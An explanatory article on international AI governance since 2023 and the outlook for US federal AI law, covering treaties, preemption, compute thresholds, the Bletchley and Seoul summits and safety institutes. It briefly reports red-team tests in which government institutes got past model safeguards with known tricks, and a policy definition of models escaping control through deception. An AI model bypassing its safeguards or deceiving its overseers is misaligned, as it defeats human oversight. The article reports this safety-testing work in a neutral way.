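# International AI governance since the 2023 summits, and the prospects for federal AI law in the United States

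## Background: international agreements, acts of Congress and preemption

International AI governance is the body of agreements, promises and institutions through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the failure or misuse of such a model in one country can do harm in another. As of December 2026, governments have not agreed on a global framework for these models. The United States, where the companies with the most capable models are based, has no general federal AI law either. Some states have passed their own AI laws, and much of the American debate is about whether Congress should override those laws. The Senate affects both international agreements and federal law, because it has to approve any treaty and a minority of senators can stop most bills.

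### Forms of international agreement

Governments nominate experts to a scientific panel, which reviews the research and publishes what its members can agree on. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A good panel makes it harder for a government to deny a risk and saves negotiators from arguing over basic facts. It cannot impose obligations, such as requiring a company to hand over a model for testing or a government to act on a finding.

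One step up is the joint declaration, a text in which governments state shared aims, often at the close of a summit. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to show that they intend no binding obligations. A government that ignores such a declaration may damage its reputation, but it breaks no law. Some declarations are binding, however, because legal force depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, not on the label alone. The Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong (1984) is a treaty, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) later gained binding character as customary law.

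Voluntary commitments usually come from companies and can be much more specific than a declaration. A company might promise to test every new model for certain dangers before release and to publish the results. Outsiders can then check whether it did, which is a reason to rank commitments a little higher than declarations, even though no court can enforce them as law and the company can rewrite them when it likes. The nearest thing to a sanction in the United States is consumer-protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving the public about its practices, but not for openly dropping a promise.

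Technical standards are detailed specifications, for instance of how to run a risk-management process or document a test. Experts draft them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Following a standard is optional unless a legislature writes it into law or a large customer requires it in a contract. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, which gives companies a strong reason to follow them even though they are voluntary. Standards are poorly suited to political questions, such as how much risk the public should bear.

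Only a treaty binds states as a matter of law. In the generic sense that the United Nations guide takes from the 1969 Vienna Convention, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. It usually takes effect in stages:

- **Signature.** Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind the state. The signatory does take on a duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
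- **Ratification.** The state declares its consent to be bound. The interval after signature gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs to carry the treaty out.
- **Entry into force.** The treaty starts to operate on the terms written into it, commonly once a fixed number of states have ratified, and only for the states that have consented.

States can also enter reservations, which exclude or alter particular provisions for themselves, provided the reservations do not contradict the treaty's purpose. And they can agree first on a general framework convention and later on a protocol with concrete duties, as they did to protect the ozone layer with the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

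Even a treaty binds only the states that join it, and there is no international police force to enforce it. Much therefore depends on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying. A treaty on AI would primarily bind governments, which would normally have to pass domestic laws to apply its terms to companies.

Before the United States can ratify a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it (67 if all 100 vote). Presidents can make some binding international agreements without that vote, on their own authority or under an existing statute. However, a later president can usually leave these agreements more easily than a treaty, and they cannot substitute for legislation that Congress has not passed.

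### How a bill becomes federal law

A bill becomes law only if the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it in identical words and the president signs it, the president lets it take effect unsigned, or Congress overrides a veto. Most bills never get near that point. According to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, committees receive far more bills than they can consider. The chair decides which ones get attention. At the decisive committee session, the markup, members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect that last vote to succeed, so scheduling one is a fairly good sign that the bill could advance, and postponing it suggests the bill is in trouble.

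In the House, a united majority can move fast because its leaders control the schedule and, through the Rules Committee, the terms of debate. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most bills, so opponents can block a bill by refusing to let debate end, a tactic known as the filibuster. To overcome it, supporters file a cloture motion signed by at least 16 senators. The Senate votes on the motion two session days later, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must agree. If they do, the Senate considers the bill for at most 30 more hours before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they will need at least four Republican votes to end debate. A simple majority could abolish the 60-vote rule by setting a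 new precedent, but Democrats disagree about whether to do so.

Because cloture takes so long, the Senate does much of its business by unanimous consent. A leader asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and it does so unless a senator objects. A senator can also warn the party leader of an objection in advance, which is called a hold. The Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate* describes holds as resting on an implicit filibuster threat. One senator cannot defeat a bill that 60 others are determined to pass, but the leader may have to go through cloture twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. The lost floor time is often reason enough to put aside a bill that is of middling priority or arrives late in the year.

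Budget reconciliation is the main way around the 60-vote requirement. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that directs certain committees to change spending or revenue. It has generally combined their proposals into one large bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which can pass the Senate by simple majority because Senate rules limit debate on it. However, the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, bars "extraneous" matter from the bill. Two of the rule's six tests matter most for AI. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other aims. A senator has to raise the objection, and the presiding officer rules on it with the advice of the Senate parliamentarian (*The Senate's Byrd Rule*, Congressional Research Service, 2025). Unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, text that violates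 it is removed and the rest of the bill goes forward.

A plain ban on state AI laws would not change federal spending or revenue, so it would very likely fail the first of those tests. Drafters can instead make the ban a condition of a federal grant, as Senate Republicans did in 2025, because the rule allows changes to the terms of federal spending. Opponents can then argue that the money is incidental to the bill's main purpose of banning state laws.

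Another route is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the Defense Department. The fiscal 2025 act was the 64th in an unbroken annual series and ran to 794 pages of policy provisions and authorizations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Members often use the NDAA to carry bills from other committees, partly because it passes so reliably. The attached measure then needs no separate cloture vote, and a president who dislikes it can block it only by vetoing the whole defense bill. But the House and Senate negotiators who settle the final text can leave the measure out, and they have good reason to if it might lose the bill votes.

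Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end must be reintroduced in the next Congress. The lame duck session falls between a November election and the start of the new Congress in early January. The old members still vote in it, including those who are retiring or have lost their seats. A party about to lose its majority therefore has a last chance to pass bills, while the other party has a reason to wait for the new Congress.

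Finally, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which Congress rarely achieves. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return, a real risk for bills passed in the last days of a lame-duck session. President Trump holds the veto until January 2029. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, argues that even without the filibuster, most Democratic bills would go to a president who can veto them.

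### Preemption of state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides the doctrine into express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied preemption, where courts infer that displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose.

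Implied preemption comes in two forms. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law. The Supreme Court has applied it to nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption displaces a state law when it is impossible to comply with both that law and federal law, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's objectives.

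Congress could therefore regulate frontier models without mentioning the states and still displace some of their laws. An explicit preemption clause does not remove the uncertainty. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules blocked certain lawsuits under state law even though the statute's preemption clause did not cover those suits. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, but Adkins and colleagues find that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently. Legislators who want to protect particular state laws therefore add a savings clause, which shields those laws from preemption. How much protection it gives depends heavily on its exact wording, according to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022).

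In the dispute over AI bills the practical question is usually which of these three designs Congress should choose:

| Design | What states may still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Keep or pass stricter rules | The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour; many states require more |
| Federal ceiling | Nothing beyond the federal standard | Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, states may not add to or vary federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate |
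| Moratorium | Nothing on the subject for a set number of years | The proposals of 2025 to suspend state AI laws |

A ceiling comes with a federal standard, but a moratorium can suspend state laws without putting any federal rule in their place, which accounts for much of the hostility to the idea. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass or not to pass a law, and that a valid preemption provision has to regulate private parties. The drafters of a moratorium therefore have reason to word it as a right of companies to operate free of certain state rules. If they instead make it a condition of federal funds, it is not, strictly speaking, preemption, because a state can turn down the money and keep its law.

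The general arguments about preemption are older than AI. Supporters of broad preemption point to the cost of complying with many different laws and to the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment and are closer to their voters, and that lawsuits under state law fill gaps left by regulators. For AI, the case for preemption depends largely on how strong the federal standard would be. A strict federal ceiling might protect the public better than a patchwork of weak state laws, but a weak ceiling would reduce protection in states that already have strict rules.

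A president generally cannot preempt state laws by executive order, as LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains. The Supremacy Clause gives supremacy to the Constitution, federal laws made under it and treaties, and an executive order, which is the president's instruction to the executive branch, is none of these. A federal regulation can preempt state laws, according to a presentation to the Vermont Legislature (2026), because Congress has given the agency that issues it the power to make binding rules. An executive order can tell agencies to write such regulations or the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Whether either works depends on what Congress has already enacted.

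### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable models need a test that a developer can apply before anybody knows what a model can do. Most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Developers can estimate it in advance with a rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used to process each token, or piece of text, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each parameter and token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. Training a model that uses a trillion parameters per token on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations.

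A training compute threshold is a point on this scale above which a rule applies. An executive order of October 2023 introduced the figure of 10^26 into American policy as a trigger for reporting to the government. The figure was several times higher than outside estimates for the largest models of that time, so the duty would apply to the next generation and not to existing products. California adopted the same number in its 2025 frontier-model law. The number has no special scientific basis, but it is convenient for later drafters to copy because companies already measure themselves against it. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

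The threshold also exempts small developers. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $140 million, far more than a university laboratory or a young company with modest funding could afford.

Training compute measures what goes into a model, so it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. As developers improve their algorithms and data, they get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a new model below a legal compute threshold can outperform an older one above it. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model compute for longer while it answers, without adding to its training compute. Legislators can combine the threshold with another test, as California did by reserving its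 heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or let a regulator change the threshold, as the AI Act allows the European Commission to do.

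## 2023: why a global framework seemed possible

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few governments had thought much about frontier models. A year later, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration about the risks, and researchers had designed international agencies in some detail. Much of the optimism about a global framework depended on the assumption that the United States would regulate its own companies first and then promote similar rules abroad.

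### Warnings and proposals, March to July

On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. No leading company paused, but the letter made front-page news. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many researchers thought the statement exaggerated, but politicians could hardly ignore such a warning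 from the companies developing the technology.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses, with independent experts auditing compliance. He also urged the United States to lead on international rules and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. The reception was friendly, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified alongside Altman, wanted to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

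Six days later Altman and two co-founders set out the international part of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would then have to answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by voluntarily doing what such an agency might require, and individual countries could then write it into law. The three wanted no licenses or audits for projects below the threshold. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year.

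Sceptics suspected that a leading company stood to gain from licensing, since it would make it harder for newcomers to compete. OpenAI's support for strict rules was clearest when they applied to future models. That same week, Altman gave the sceptics more reason for suspicion by suggesting that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. He withdrew the remark within days.

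On July 18, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating a new UN body for AI and was convening an advisory board to propose options by the end of the year.

### Company promises and government texts, July to October

On July 21 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models for security risks before release and to share information about managing risks, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) adds that they would protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), use watermarks to help people recognise AI-generated images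 and sound, and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, according to the Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023).

The promises were loosely worded. The companies did not agree on what test result would be bad enough to stop a release, and they later kept the promises unevenly. But the administration presented the commitments as a first step. In its fact sheet for the event, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, the administration had also consulted governments including those of Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab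 Emirates. The consultations suggest that it hoped other countries would copy the commitments. Eight more companies joined in September.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced a fairly similar text. Its leaders had started the Hiroshima Process at their May summit in Hiroshima, Japan, and on October 30 they published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, share information about incidents, and protect model weights from theft. Initially, there was no system for checking whether companies that endorsed the code followed it.

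China, which is not in the G7, had made its own proposal twelve days earlier. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18 at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's foreign infrastructure programme. In the initiative, China called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for United Nations talks on an international institution to govern AI. It also insisted that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. The last point was plainly aimed at the United States, which had tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China the day before. Both powers therefore publicly supported some international governance, but they disagreed about where to negotiate it. The United States worked mainly through its allies, while China preferred the United Nations, where developing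 countries have a large majority.

Biden signed his executive order on October 30, the same day the G7 released its code. Under the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most capable models. They had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against attack
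- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities

Until the department set its own criteria, these duties applied above the 10^26 threshold, or above 10^23 operations if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

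The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. Biden used it to obtain information. The order gave no agency the power to license a frontier model or stop its release, which was central to Altman's proposal. But its definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control through deception, so it treated some of the more speculative warnings as official concerns.

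The order also made international cooperation American policy. Biden instructed the State Department to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" and to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those made in July. The government would promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". These policies rested on one president's authority, and President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

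### The Bletchley summit

Two days after the order, governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had invited China despite objections from within his own party, and a Chinese vice-minister attended. Russia was absent. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They included the United States, China and most large European countries, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda.

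The signatories saw particular safety risks in frontier models and in some dangerous specialised systems. They worried about deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that do not act as people intend. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed that many of the risks were international by nature, so governments should deal with them together. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies in response and support an international research network.

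The United States and China both accepted this language, which was a diplomatic success made easier by its vagueness. The declaration has no training compute threshold, no duty to report incidents, no right of inspection and no plan for a new institution. It does not mention military AI or the possibility of slowing development. The governments agreed that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans, as far as the context allowed. The text twice allows for different approaches based on national circumstances and laws. Apart from an intention to meet again in 2024, it contains no dates.

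Britain was less restrained in its own announcements, using the phrase "landmark agreement" in the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The more practical results were separate from the declaration. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science and that Britain had launched the world's first AI safety institute. Chambers reported that South Korea would co-host a virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit.

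On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and companies could cooperate on testing the next generation of models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading Western developers, but not China. These talks were more specific than the earlier ones, and Britain had limited them to governments that already had fairly close relations.

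### Designs for international institutions

Two papers from that summer show what a fuller framework might have looked like. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compared several models, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) worked out one of them in detail. Academics wrote both papers with employees of AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI for the first and Microsoft for the second.

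The least demanding of the proposed institutions was a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose main conclusions governments approve line by line. Such a panel needs enough research to assess. Ho and colleagues pointed out that 234 scientists wrote a recent IPCC assessment from about 14,000 papers, whereas there was comparatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. The panel also needs governments not to interfere with its experts, which is harder to ensure when the research is limited. Ho and colleagues considered the panel's aim worthwhile in most circumstances but thought smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

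An inspectorate like the IAEA would go much further. Countries would declare their large data centres and training runs, and international inspectors would check the declarations. This would work only if inspectors could detect secret projects and governments let them near valuable technology. Negotiators have agreed on verification for chemical weapons, for example, but not for biological ones. The analogy also had a flaw. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections are meant to verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons, as Trager and colleagues noted. The nuclear powers have good reason to support this system because they all want to keep others from getting the bomb. In AI, the most important places to inspect would be in the United States and China. The IAEA also has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

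Trager and colleagues therefore proposed certifying jurisdictions instead of inspecting companies. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI, and each country would apply them through its own regulator. In the paper's example, a country would license the training and deployment of models trained with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold Biden soon adopted. It would also license developers and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organization would then judge whether the country had adequate laws and could enforce them. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies.

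Countries would enforce the system through trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how countries supervise their airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. To strengthen enforcement, countries that did not apply the trade restrictions could lose their own certificates. International agreements often fail because no country wants to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this system, punishment would be the default, and countries would have to act together to prevent it.

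The plan needed three things that did not yet exist. Governments had to agree on minimum standards. Most of the large markets had to join, because a country could otherwise sell its products elsewhere, and the departure of one important member might cause a general collapse. The leading AI countries also had to regulate at home. Trager and colleagues presumed that regulators in those countries had begun to do this, and thought it likely that systems combining licensing and legal liability would emerge within a few years, but no such system emerged in the United States. That expectation was the weakest assumption in an otherwise careful paper, although it did not look unreasonable after a spring of hearings and company appeals for regulation.

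The fourth idea was a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. In the version Ho and colleagues discussed, governments and companies would give leading researchers ample computing power and access to advanced models to work on making AI safe. This would avoid the question of who may regulate whom. But the companies would have to share models worth billions of dollars, and the project might draw safety researchers away from where new models are built. Part of the access problem looked solvable, because outsiders can test a model's behaviour without seeing its weights, and researchers who study its inner workings do not always need the newest one.

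A related proposal, inspired by the vaccine alliance Gavi, was to buy or develop advanced AI for countries that could not afford their own. That would give poorer countries, which had mostly been asked to accept rules, a reason to join an agreement. But a general-purpose model that can help with medicine can also help with weapons.

### Was it realistic?

A global framework seemed practical partly because there were few AI developers. The United States produced 16 of the significant machine-learning systems of 2022, Britain eight and China three, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce. Private companies did most of the work, so governments could begin with ordinary regulation and leave arms control, which is much slower, for later. The companies also had reasons to accept common rules. Complying with different regulations in every country is expensive, and a disaster caused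 by one developer could turn the public against all of them, much as the Chernobyl accident damaged the whole nuclear industry.

Chips offered a way to control AI. Unlike an algorithm, a chip can't simply be copied, and only a few companies in a few countries can make the most advanced ones. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. These restrictions showed that governments could control the supply chain, but also made China less likely to trust an international system built on the same controls.

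Moving quickly had some historical precedent. In 1944, 52 governments took little more than a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager and colleagues wanted the Bletchley summit to set milestones for an AI body, and wanted governments to settle its structure within six months. The Bletchley Declaration has no such milestones.

Many critics doubted that extinction was the right thing to worry about. In June an editorial in *Nature* complained that talk of a future AI doomsday distracted from present harms such as bias and disinformation. A regulator with the power to test models would arguably be useful against both, and Trager and colleagues designed their standards to be expandable. But governments that disagreed about the danger would be unlikely to accept the same restrictions.

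Others thought regulation would let China take the lead. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding replied in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that China regulated its own developers heavily. This was a good answer in 2023, but it depended on the size of the American lead.

The fear of espionage was harder to dismiss. An inspector who learns enough to judge a model's safety may also learn how to copy the model. With certification, only the national regulator would see a company's secrets, and the international body could adopt the precautions that the IAEA takes with intelligence from its members, such as restricting it to a few trusted staff. Trager and colleagues expected these measures to reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because writing some good safety standards requires knowledge of the latest methods.

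Finally, it was unclear how long control over computing power would last. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, which many organisations could afford. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to watch far more developers. Thieves could also copy a finished model and run it with much less computing power than it took to train. These problems are perhaps the best argument for having acted quickly in 2023, but they are also a reason to doubt that any agreement based on chips alone would have held for long.

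Within the US government, the willingness to pursue a global framework came mostly from the president and his staff. Republicans controlled the House, and Democrats had 51 votes in the Senate, so a bill would have needed nine Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. A treaty would have needed even more Republican support.

### Schumer's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, led the main effort in the Senate. He argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for such a fast-moving and unfamiliar subject. With the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he organised nine closed-door AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6, where senators heard from more than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and civil-rights advocates.

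Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg all attended Schumer's first forum. Schumer asked the guests whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. The question was so broad that supporters of licensing and supporters of voluntary standards could both say yes. Later forums covered work, elections, privacy, legal liability, copyright, catastrophic risks and national security.

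Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, criticised the decision to let technology billionaires advise the Senate in private. The week before the first forum, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had published a more specific plan, under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, much as Altman had suggested in May. Schumer's forums educated many senators and kept the subject bipartisan, but any legislation would still have to go through the committees. When the four organisers published their conclusions in May 2024, they called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left most regulatory questions to those committees.

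## 2024: company commitments, safety institutes and the first treaty

Britain and South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to Bletchley, six days after the four senators published their conclusions. The summit, held on May 21 and 22, 2024, was smaller than Bletchley and partly virtual, but it led to the most specific promises AI companies had yet made. Later that year, a group of governments linked their AI safety institutes, and the first binding treaty on AI opened for signature. Congress passed no comparable law, and most of what companies and governments agreed to in 2024 was voluntary.

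### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. They agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies, each company would:

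- assess the risks of a model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them
- explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its weights
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all

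The companies also promised to assign people and money to this work, report publicly on it, and share more sensitive details with their home governments where appropriate.

OpenAI's thresholds for biology are a good example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing it.

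The promise not to build a model at all went well beyond what the White House had obtained in 2023. However, each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them, and can change its approach if it publicly explains why.

Four more companies signed after the summit. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online tracker, accounts for the other eight:

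| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The deadline probably helped, as the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scientific review that Bengio leads. But none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed the commitments.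 Inflection's lack of a framework is more understandable, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the summit.

Some of the published frameworks omit the hardest parts of the Seoul commitments. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The other three are not necessarily in breach, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on other measures, such as estimates of risk. More seriously, only six frameworks contain conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting either one.

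The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that four of those six companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One argument for this is that the public may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one continues. But the Seoul commitments contain no exception for competition, and competitive pressure is the main reason to want such a promise.

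Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about its grades for companies, but less so about the weakened pledges, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the frameworks. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. This may justify a different kind of framework, but it hardly explains having none, since Meta published one while it was still releasing the weights of its best models.

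### The network of AI safety institutes

At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024, with a first meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network was meant to get the institutes to use similar methods, so that governments could rely on each other's tests and companies would not have to go through ten different sets.

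The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering from a given text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. The institutes mostly learned how many details, such as prompts and model settings, they had to agree on before they could compare results.

Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025. Participants used more than 6,000 translated prompts to test two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They asked for help with crimes, for instance, or tried to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. The safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and were often somewhat weaker outside English. The AI models that graded the answers also made mistakes, so human reviewers were still needed. A third exercise that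 summer looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Its organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in how well particular models performed.

Governments learned little from any of this about models that companies had not yet released. To learn more, the American and British institutes relied on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American institute could get around Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known tricks. The o1 model solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The institutes gave their findings to the companies but had no power to delay a release.

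In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the meeting. CAISI (2026) has since promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so the Trump administration evidently considers the network worth keeping.

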